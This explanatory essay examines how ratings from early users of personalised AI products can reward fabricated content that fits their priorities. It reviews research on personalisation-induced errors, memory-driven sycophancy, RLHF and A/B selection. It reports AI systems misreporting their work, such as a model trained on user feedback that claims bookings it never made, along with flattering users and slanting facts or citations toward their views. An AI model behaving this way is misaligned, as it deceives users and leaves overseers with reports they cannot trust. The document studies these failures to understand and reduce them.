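# When early user feedback rewards false content that fits the user's priorities

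## How can praise from early users reward false content?

A personalised AI product tailors its answers to a user's profile, stated priorities or past conversations. Companies often try such a product on a limited group of people in a pilot, or beta test, before general release. Much of what they learn is how well these first users liked the product. Users can see at once whether an answer fits their priorities, but they can seldom tell whether it is true. They may therefore praise invented content that suits them as readily as a true report, and the company may then develop the product to produce more such content.

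Suppose a company pilots a tool that writes a weekly news briefing for each subscriber. One reader said when she signed up that she cares about clean rivers. Her briefing reports that a volunteer project on her local river has cut pollution by 40 per cent in a year. The project exists, but nobody has measured its results. The tool's language model, a program that generates text, produced the figure without a source. The reader marks the item "excellent" because it concerns her river, is short and clear, and brings welcome news. Even a careful reader would have had to telephone the project to catch the error. An accurate item would have included the fact that the project had published no results yet, and she might well have given it a lower mark.

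One mistaken rating does little damage by itself. The worry concerns a chain with four links:

1. The system produces errors that lean towards the user, such as a success figure for someone who hopes for success.
2. The user rates those errors well.
3. The ratings steer the training of the model or the choice of which version to release.
4. Fact-checks come too late, or carry too little weight, to change the outcome.

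Even if the tool's made-up figures were initially gloomy as often as cheerful, readers who rewarded the cheerful ones would push the tool towards them. This could only happen if the tool already made up some figures, since ratings can only favour something that appears in its answers.

Even where checks exist, they can fail. Staff found errors in the Washington Post's AI-made podcast, for instance. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained in its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used its evaluations of false content mainly to track progress, and that they did not directly block a launch. It promised to let problems with false content block launches in future.

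### What a pilot measures

ChatGPT Pulse was a real product much like the river briefing. OpenAI released a preview to Pro subscribers in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system did research each night based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps, and delivered short cards the next day. College students had already given early feedback, and the company planned to learn from early use before offering Pulse on a second plan and, eventually, to everyone. It also warned that Pulse would not always get things right, but its example was a failure of relevance that a user would notice immediately, a tip for a project the user had already completed.

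By June 2026 OpenAI was retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, reports that the company had learned that such updates are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer, and that people had engaged strongly with the tasks inside Pulse. These lessons are about usefulness and engagement, and neither document gives an accuracy rate for the cards. OpenAI may have measured one privately, since companies rarely publish error rates in pages that explain a product.

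User feedback is everything a company learns from the people using its product. Users give some of it on purpose, through a thumbs-up, an emoji, a survey answer or a choice between two answers shown side by side. The company infers the rest from their behaviour, such as whether they open the briefing, save an item or come back the next week. All of this is easy to collect, and a thumbs-down usually points to a fault. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The river reader's "excellent" could mean that the item was on topic, well written or cheering, and the company can't tell which from the rating alone.

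Her rating is also author-coupled, which means that the person who made the request judges the answer. Paid raters, by contrast, score a stranger's conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so training cannot fit its answers to that one person's weaknesses. The conversation or the profile reveals a good deal about a user, which makes this kind of fitting possible when the user is the rater.

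One of their experiments shows how praise can reward false content when users see only part of what happened. A chatbot tried to book a ticket through a software tool, which returned an error, but the user saw only the chatbot's message. Users tended to give bad feedback to messages that mentioned the error and good feedback to false reports of a successful booking. After training on that feedback, the model reported bookings that did not exist. Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows how this can happen but not how often real customers would be fooled. The gap in what the user can see is still realistic enough, and the river reader has one too because she never looks at the source.

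Many companies also run A/B tests, in which they give users different versions of a product at random and compare what the users do. Suppose the briefing company tests two versions on 500 readers each. Version A prints a figure only when it has a source, while version B supplies unsourced figures where A would leave a gap. Readers of A mark 70 per cent of items "excellent", and readers of B mark 78 per cent. Because the readers were assigned at random, the company can be fairly confident that the difference came from the versions and not from B getting more generous readers. It then knows which version readers like better, but it can't tell which is more accurate unless somebody also checks a sample of items against their sources. OpenAI lists thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns as the measures for its own small-scale A/B tests.

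### Fabrication, sycophancy and harmless personalisation

People often run three things together when they complain that an AI product tells users what they want to hear.

Fabrication is false content that a system presents as fact, whatever the cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as everyday names for the same thing, and traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from statistical patterns in its training text. The result is often accurate, although accuracy is not the goal of the prediction. Reports on environmental projects tend to contain a percentage, so a model is likely to produce one whether or not anyone measured anything. This explanation doesn't involve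 the user. A briefing can give the wrong opening date for a bridge, for example, even if the error pleases no one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgement. The definition excludes mistakes that a model would make without any hint of what the user believes. Because agreeing with a user who is right is appropriate, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A sycophantic answer need not contain any invented fact. If the reader had written that the project must be working because the water looks clearer, a plain "you're right" would be sycophantic.

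Some personalisation does no harm. The tool can put river news at the top and write it in the brisk style the reader likes. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the published rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, makes roughly this distinction between fact and taste. It says models should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions and respect the individual's preferences on matters of taste, such as a fondness for anchovy ice cream. By that standard, the reader's interests may decide which river she hears about but should not affect the pollution figure. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a briefing that carried only good news about rivers could mislead her even if every sentence were true.

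Asking for the same facts with and without the user's profile helps to show whether the profile contributed to an error. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to define a "personalization-induced hallucination" as an error that the model makes with the user's history but not without it. Suppose the company deletes the reader's profile and asks again about the river project. If the 40 per cent figure disappears, the profile helped to cause it. If the figure stays, it was an ordinary fabrication that happened to please her. Either way, it counts as a tailored fabrication here because it fits what she values, and she would presumably rate it the same.

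It is harder to say whether the river item is also sycophantic, because the reader never claimed that the project was a success. Shapira and colleagues allow for stances that a user only implies or that build up over earlier messages. One could argue that a declared love of clean rivers implies a hope that the clean-up is working, but a hope is weaker than a belief. Studies of sycophancy that test whether a model gives in to a mistaken claim apply to the river case only to the extent that a user's hopes and priorities influence a model in the same way as such a claim.

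### Selection by training and selection by product decision

Ratings can change a product's behavior by changing its model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already write. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

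The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices. If they preferred river items with impressive figures and never checked the figures, it will score impressive figures highly whether or not they are real. Even praise for true items may contribute to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that preference data full of correct claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. If their reasoning extends to good news, readers who praise real good news could teach a model to associate good news in general with reward.

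Textbook RLHF uses comparisons between answers, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. Williams and colleagues used a training method that accepts these single ratings. They repeatedly collected conversations, trained the model on the ratings, and collected new conversations with the changed model. They explain that companies might want to train on user reactions because the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the method could fit answers more closely to each person. In practice, user ratings may be one of several reward signals. OpenAI describes combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

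A company can also leave the model unchanged and use ratings only to decide which version to release. In the briefing company's A/B test, version B scores 78 per cent against 70, so the company ships it. Every subscriber now gets the version that produces false figures, although no one trained a model to produce them. Any firm that rents a model and controls only the instructions, sources and layout can select a version this way.

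Best-of-N is a procedure that draws N answers from a fixed model, scores them all and keeps the highest scorer. Shapira and colleagues prove that it makes an unwanted behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the top-scoring answers, even though the model never changes. A larger N concentrates the choice further on the highest scorers. A product team that tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the best-liked one is doing something similar. The proof shows that ratings can do harm even when nobody trains on them, but it concerns answers to a single request, so the comparison with whole products is an analogy.

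Both routes can favour tailored fabrications, and one release can involve both, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. After a product decision, the company can still compare the new version with the old one item by item and find the invented figures. But training affects the model's behaviour more broadly, so fabrication that was rewarded in river news may also appear in an item about hospitals that no pilot user rated.

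### Separate evidence for each link

No study found so far tests the whole chain. Sun and colleagues examine how a user's history distorts factual answers, but in their experiments nobody rates those answers and no model is trained on ratings. Williams and colleagues connect ratings to repeated training, but their users are simulated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study preference data, training with automated judges, and user profiles separately in one paper. They inspect the human preference data without training a model on them, and find a weak preference for agreement that varies between datasets. That finding is a reason for caution about the step from users to ratings, which the river example makes look natural.

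The closest example of a full loop comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulates a recommender in which a language model helps to write user profiles or choose items, and the recommendations are fed back into the training data over many rounds. False signals from the language model entered the loop, and the pattern of recommendations gradually reinforced itself. By default, however, the simulation counts every recommended item as consumed, without any simulated user judging its quality, so the loop doesn't involve praise.

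Good evidence for each link would not quite establish the whole chain, because the same errors have to be involved at every link. For example, a user's profile might mostly distort answers to trivia questions, while users reward flattering remarks about their own work. Both effects would be real, but neither would put a false pollution figure in the river reader's briefing.

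## Do personalised systems make errors that lean towards the user?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a language model with information about its user sometimes gets facts wrong that it would get right for a stranger. In several of these experiments, the extra errors lean towards something the user once said or liked. The effect ranges from nothing in some models to a large share of the answers in others. Most of the experiments involve a user with a mistaken belief, whereas the river reader only had a hope.

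### Errors that appear only with the user's history

Sun and colleagues define a personalisation-induced hallucination as an error that a model makes only when it has the user's history. The definition does not depend on what the user wants. For example, a woman who has often chatted about the Danube might ask which river runs through Prague. If the model answers "the Danube" only when it has her history, the error counts, even though she has no stake in the answer.

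PFQABench is a set of 1,000 test questions designed to provoke such errors. It covers 500 users, whose histories come from an existing collection of long chat records. Half the questions are about the user and can only be answered using the user's history, while the rest are about the world and have the same answer for everyone.

They tried four common ways of giving a model the history. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the old chats for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. PAG adds a summary of the user, and DPL adds an analysis of what sets this user apart from others. LLM-TRSR builds its summary in stages, revising it with each new block of history. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 8.8 per cent of the factual questions correctly with RAG, 17.2 per cent with PAG, 12.0 per cent with DPL and 17.6 per cent with LLM-TRSR. Two Qwen2.5 models scored between 17.6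 and 40.4 per cent.

The researchers looked for confusing questions, so these figures are not base rates and don't mean that personalised assistants get four facts in five wrong. They wanted questions that resembled the user's earlier conversations but whose answers did not appear there. For every session in a user's history, they retrieved the ten most similar factual questions, ranked the pooled candidates by how often and how closely they matched, and drew one question per user from the top 100. This is a sensible way to study an error that may be rare, but it provides little evidence of how often the error happens in ordinary use.

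The prompts probably lowered the scores further. All four included an instruction to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, which is a poor way to answer a question about the world. A second model then marked as wrong any response that lacked the correct answer, so a reply that the chats did not mention the subject would have counted as an error, just like an invented answer. The main results also include no score for the same models without any history, so we can't tell how many of the errors meet the definition.

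An experiment that varied how much of the user's history went into the RAG prompt gives better evidence that the history does harm. As the share of history increased, factual accuracy fell in all three models. The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. Longer prompts might explain part of it, since extra text from any source can distract a model.

### Removing the history's influence inside the model

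A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues describe the effect of personalisation as the difference between two hidden states:

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

Here x is the question, u is the user's history, h(x) is the hidden state for the question alone, and h(x, u) is the hidden state when the model has both. The authors argue that v overlaps with the direction in which the model represents the fact, so adding the history can push the model away from the fact as well as change the style of the answer. If the two directions were at right angles, the history could change the style without affecting the fact.

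In support of this, the researchers compared the final-layer states of answers that Llama wrote with and without history. The two differed more when the personalised answer was wrong. This is weak support, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so its final-layer states would differ whatever caused the error. A second measurement avoids this problem by keeping the words fixed. For questions that were answered correctly without the history but wrongly with it, the researchers calculated the probability of the correct answer at each layer under both conditions. Choosing these questions guaranteed a gap at some layer, but the gap was widest in the upper layers, and the researchers used this to decide where to intervene.

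Their remedy first picks the layer where the history has the most effect. A simple classifier uses the hidden state at that layer to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a fact. Under "hard removal", if the risk exceeds a threshold, the system subtracts v, and the model continues as if it had never received the history. A mixed version makes smaller adjustments when the risk is low and removes the history's influence completely when it is high. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

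| Method | Factual, no remedy | Factual, hard removal | Factual, mixed | Personal, no remedy | Personal, hard removal | Personal, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 17.2 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 46.4 |
| DPL | 12.0 | 75.1 | 78.4 | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| RAG | 8.8 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 34.8 |
| LLM-TRSR | 17.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 28.4 | 18.4 | 24.8 |

Hard removal raised scores on factual questions by 63 to 72 percentage points and lowered scores on personal ones by 9 or 10 points. The drop on personal questions was smaller in the Qwen models, between 1 and 5 points. The mixed version kept most of the factual gain with a smaller loss on personal questions. The recovery to around 80 per cent also suggests that the model could have answered most of the questions and that the history had interfered.

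It is less clear how well this would work in a real product. The researchers trained the classifier on factual questions where the user's history had made the answer worse and personal questions where it had made the answer better, so the classifier could succeed just by telling questions about the world from questions about the user. An item in the river briefing involves both, since the reader's interests determine the topic and the pollution figure is a claim about the world. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which a firm that rents a closed model doesn't have.

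### Would the errors mislead people?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a learner picks up false beliefs from a personalised teacher. Two small Llama models acted as learners and four larger models as teachers. The researchers chose 100 questions that the learner could not answer alone, let it question the teacher until it was satisfied, and then asked for a final answer. Learners with personalised teachers were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average (p = 0.016, so a gap at least this large would occur less than 2 per cent of the time if personalisation made no difference).

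The teachers differed in more than personalisation, however. The standard teacher had instructions to explain the answer in detail, step by step, while the personalised one had instructions to answer concisely from the chat history. A shorter explanation may teach less. Adding the mixed remedy to the personalised teachers raised the learners' accuracy by 7.0 per cent on average, so if those teachers kept the concise instructions, the difference in instructions can't account for the whole gap.

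A small language model is also a poor substitute for a person, who may know something about the subject or look it up elsewhere. Personalisation can also help people form more accurate beliefs, as the title of *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) indicates. A model can use information about its reader to explain a fact well.

### Some of the errors favour nobody

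A user profile can make a model less accurate without pulling its answers towards what the user would like to be true. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a user preference added. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B then got 5 per cent of them wrong, GPT-4o-mini got 11.5 per cent wrong, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, got 26 per cent wrong.

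Many of these preferences were about style, such as short answers or practical examples. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could lead the model to skip a necessary step. A user who likes short answers has no reason to prefer the resulting wrong answer, but even a harmless-looking request about style can make answers somewhat less accurate.

Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by using one model call to answer the question without the user's preferences and another to rewrite the answer to suit the user. For Llama 3 70B, the share of answers that were either wrong or ill-suited to the user fell from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent. In the briefing company's case, the tool would work out the pollution figure before using the reader's profile. Unlike hard removal, this method requires no access to the model's internals.

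### Errors that follow what the user said

Many assistants now use a memory system, which extracts notes from past chats, stores them, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Tests of these systems give better evidence about whether errors lean towards the user, because the researchers decide in advance which wrong answer the memory points to.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, asked objective questions after conversations that contained a misleading memory. The memories were natural remarks about the user's experience or taste. For example, a user might mention liking a certain city and later ask which city is the country's capital. Without any memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent of the questions correctly. With seven different memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent, and the share of answers that matched the misleading memory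 rose from 18.7 per cent to between 32.0 and 42.7 per cent. Some answers matched even without the memory because some of the wrong answers were tempting anyway. For every system, the rise in matching answers was at least as large as the fall in accuracy, so the extra errors overwhelmingly matched the memory.

The city example is closer to the river reader's case than most, since it involves a preference and no false claim. But these questions, like those in PFQABench, were designed to expose models' errors. In a weekly briefing, a memory and a question would rarely match so closely.

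In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), the user states an actual misconception. For each question, the researchers had a language model invent a plausible misconception and the wrong option it would lead to. They then simulated a chat in which a user voiced the misconception, and counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that wrong option. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.3 per cent of the time when asked again without any context, 1.1 per cent with the full earlier chat in the prompt, and between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent with three commercial memory systems.

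These rates are low, but most of the extra errors lean towards the user. With Mem0, one of the three systems, 5.1 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent when the researchers just repeated the question. Switches to the user's own misconception account for 2.2 percentage points of this 2.9-point increase.

The effect was far larger on moral dilemmas, where GPT-5.2 moved to the user's side 5.7 per cent of the time with the chat in the prompt and between 18.1 and 41.2 per cent with a memory system. The dilemmas came from a collection that left out controversial norms, but unlike a pollution figure, they still call for judgement, so the science results are the better guide to factual errors in a briefing.

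Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the memory system's notes, which may record what the user believes but omit the assistant's correction. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation, switches fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent on the moral questions and from 4.3 to 1.3 per cent on the science questions. Accuracy on a separate test of recall did not fall. Having the simulated user accept the correction during the chat also helped a great deal.

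Memory moves the model towards what the user said, which can help or harm depending on whether the user was right. When the simulated user had been right, the stored notes corrected between 38 and 43 per cent of the model's wrong science answers. A well-informed user may therefore get more accurate answers from a personalised product.

Xiang and colleagues instructed the model to use memory only when appropriate. This helped most when stored memories conflicted with evidence, but performance fell by 13 to 21 per cent on tasks where the model should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse in all four set-ups they tried.

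### The same question from different users

The experiments that come closest to studying tailored fabrication keep the question fixed and change only the user. A company could run the same comparison during a pilot.

On matters of opinion, models adjust their answers to the person asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political survey questions along with short biographies of the user. When the biography described the user as liberal, the answers became more liberal in every model with enough usable data, and a conservative biography moved them the other way. These questions have no correct answer, so the shifts are not factual errors.

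Models' answers seem to vary less with the user on established facts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which users ranging from sceptics to people who accept the evidence asked about the safety of vaccines. A judge model scored the answers, giving 10 for full agreement with the evidence. Versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma kept to the evidence, although Gemma declined to answer some users. Grok, xAI's assistant, departed from it, scoring 6.98 when the user gave no identity, 5.21 on average with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones. The results for climate change were similar, with Grok again the exception.

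This is probably the most direct evidence that an assistant can slant a factual answer towards its user, and also that it doesn't have to. But vaccine safety is a well-known dispute, and developers have had good reason to prepare their models for it. Few will have thought about a volunteer project on a local river, where the model has no well-known answer to rely on.

A personalised product can also lean towards its user in the sources it cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. Only a short memory about the user changed. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no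 detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered.

One of the ten results for each question made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. Hagar tested a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Adding this memory raised citations of the false article by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which went from citing the false article in 24 per cent of answers to 54 per cent, while the three OpenAI models never cited the false articles. A model might cite such an article to rebut it or because it bears on the user's theory, so a citation is not an endorsement. Even so, this user would come across false material more often than someone else who asked the same question.

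All of these tests use invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from 38 students, who made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers asked five models for advice on personal conflicts taken from an online forum, which had judged that the person asking had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at wrongdoing. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30 per cent of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

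The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. The raw conversations without that instruction had much smaller effects on these three models, between 2 and 12 points. Unrelated conversations that didn't come from any particular user also made Gemini more agreeable, by 9 points, so some of what looks like flattery of a particular user may be a general effect of long prompts.

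The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no overall difference to these ratings. But when the model could work out the student's views, its explanations moved towards them by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Two weeks of chat about coursework and recipes may reveal little about a person's politics. In Hagar's experiment, a single sentence was enough because it stated the preference outright. The river reader did much the same when she said at sign-up that she cares about clean rivers.

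## Do people rate welcome answers above accurate ones?

When the river reader rated her briefing item, she could tell that it suited her but not whether the 40 per cent figure was true. In experiments, people in a similar position often rated the more welcome answer higher. But people also lost trust in chatbots that flattered them too openly or turned out to be wrong, so it matters which of these situations a pilot resembles.

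### How many fabrications would users have to catch?

Whether invented content earns better ratings than accurate content depends on how often users catch it and how they react when they do. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a tailored fabrication gets a thumbs-up 85 per cent of the time if the reader doesn't notice it. An accurate answer to the same request gets one 68 per cent of the time, because the truth is sometimes dull or disappointing. A fabrication that the reader catches gets one only 20 per cent of the time, from people who like the item despite the error. If readers catch a share c of the fabrications before they rate them, the average approval of fabrications is

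0.85 × (1 − c) + 0.20 × c = 0.85 − 0.65c

Fabrications beat accurate answers as long as this is above 0.68, which means

c < (0.85 − 0.68) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

So fabrications get higher approval than accurate answers whenever readers catch fewer than about 26 per cent of the fabrications. Approval for fabrications averages 78.5 per cent if readers catch one in ten, well above the figure for accurate answers, but falls to 59 per cent if they catch four in ten.

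The top of the fraction is the extra approval users give welcome content, and the bottom is the drop in approval when they catch an error. Changing either one shifts the break-even point a lot.

| Case | Fabrication, unnoticed | Accurate answer | Fabrication, caught | Fabrications win if users catch fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 26% |
| Smaller premium for welcome content | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 14% |
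| Users forgive errors more easily | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Users find the welcome content suspicious | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.20 | never |

Only errors that users catch before rating count towards c. If the river reader calls the project a week later and learns that nobody has measured anything, the company has already recorded her "excellent" rating. The calculation also assumes that catching one error doesn't affect how she rates later items, which is doubtful for a product she uses every week.

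### Advice that takes the user's side

Much of the experimental evidence on this question concerns advice and opinions, where an answer can be welcome without containing invented facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments (with the analysis plan published in advance) with 2,405 participants.

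In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which an online community had decided they were in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher participants rated the endorsing replies on scales from 1 to 7, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

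| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.64 (0.30–0.97) | 0.90 (0.56–1.25) | 0.46 (0.27–0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 (0.14–0.79) | 0.68 (0.33–1.02) | 0.43 (0.23–0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 (0.23–0.98) | 0.68 (0.26–1.09) | 0.45 (0.22–0.68) |
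| Willingness to return | 0.83 (0.42–1.23) | 0.96 (0.55–1.38) | 0.61 (0.33–0.88) |

In relative terms, perceived quality rose by 9 to 15 per cent, trust by 6 to 9 per cent and willingness to return by 13 per cent. Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbot was taking their side, and often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". After the live chat, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

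A percentage change on a rating scale is not the same as a change in the share of thumbs-up. But if being welcome also raised a river item's share of thumbs-up by 9 to 15 per cent, readers would approve of an unnoticed fabrication 74 to 78 per cent of the time instead of 85. The break-even catch rate would fall from 26 per cent to between 11 and 18, so fabricating would still increase approval if readers caught one fabrication in twenty.

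The real rating advantage of good news about a river could be even smaller. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Someone who is told that she treated a friend badly has a personal reason to dislike the answer. Someone who reads an accurate river item learns only that no results exist yet, which is disappointing but not a criticism of her.

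People show a similar preference in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them. They also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. A company running a pilot might try to correct for flattery by asking users whether the product is fair, but on this evidence, users would rate the flattering version as fair too.

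In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Validation accounted for most of the enjoyment, and one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes. The people who enjoyed a conversation most were therefore not necessarily the most misled. An invented success figure could both please the river reader and change her attitude, since it confirms her hopes and gives her an apparent reason for them.

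### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to comparing approval with accuracy. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a baseline with no special instructions, and two sycophantic versions instructed to support the user either mildly or strongly. All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on an ordinary knowledge test. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7 and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7. The objective version evidently had no more knowledge than the others, but it was much better at keeping to a correct answer.

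Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. It also scored lowest of the four on respect, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI. People may sincerely want accuracy in general and still give a lower rating to an assistant that provides it.

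However, the researchers measured accuracy in one task and approval in another. The participants never saw the wrong answers that the sycophantic versions gave under pressure, so they were not choosing false answers over true ones. They may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them, and a more tactful version might have scored better. A second study, in which 198 people asked for feedback on their emails, found no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts.

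The strongly sycophantic version also did no better with users than the baseline. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three tests, so it may have agreed as much as people wanted. If so, a company that pilots two friendly versions of a product might find no difference in ratings, even if one is far less reliable.

### Citations that only look like evidence

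For a product that reports facts, votes on search assistants are more relevant than ratings of advice. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search and could vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks they collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. Users voted on answers to their own questions, and they did not vote at random. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

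The researchers estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 for the number of each. Some of the irrelevant citations came close to fabrication, because the answering model had made up a connection between the page and the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

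These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason, such as covering more material. The result also doesn't show whether users prefer good news, because irrelevant citations don't tell them what they hope to hear. It does suggest that users seldom open the sources before they vote. A link under the river item might therefore raise its rating without making anyone more likely to catch the invented figure.

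A more encouraging comparison comes from Miroyan and colleagues, who tested one model with and without web search on a general chat site. They removed the inline citations so that these could not influence the vote. Users showed no overall preference, but they favoured the version with search when they had asked for a fact. So people can reward better information even without a visible source. The researchers attribute the preference to the precise figures, dates and names that search usually supplies, but a model can also invent figures that are just as precise, such as "40 per cent in a year".

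### Forer's personality sketches

Psychologists studied a similar problem long before chatbots. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches were identical. Most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book, and nearly anyone could accept them. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On a scale from 0 to 5, 16 students rated the sketch 5, 18 rated it 4, four rated it 3 and one rated it 2, for an average of 4.26.

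The sketch was only partly flattering, despite how people often describe it. Thirty-five students agreed that they were worried and insecure inside, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The sketch succeeded mainly because it seemed personal. Most of its statements were true of most students, but it falsely implied that the test had discovered something about each of them in particular.

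Forer's students also rated the test itself, and all but one gave it a 4 or a 5. The most critical student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Across the class, students' ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. Forer concluded that an overall rating is likely to be more misleading than separate judgements of each statement. A company that asks pilot users "How was your briefing this week?" is collecting this kind of overall rating.

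In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with supposed AI predictions. Their 238 participants played an investment game and filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality. They then read invented predictions about their own investing, which the researchers attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received positive predictions and half negative ones. For the reference group in the researchers' statistical model, a positive AI prediction scored 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53).

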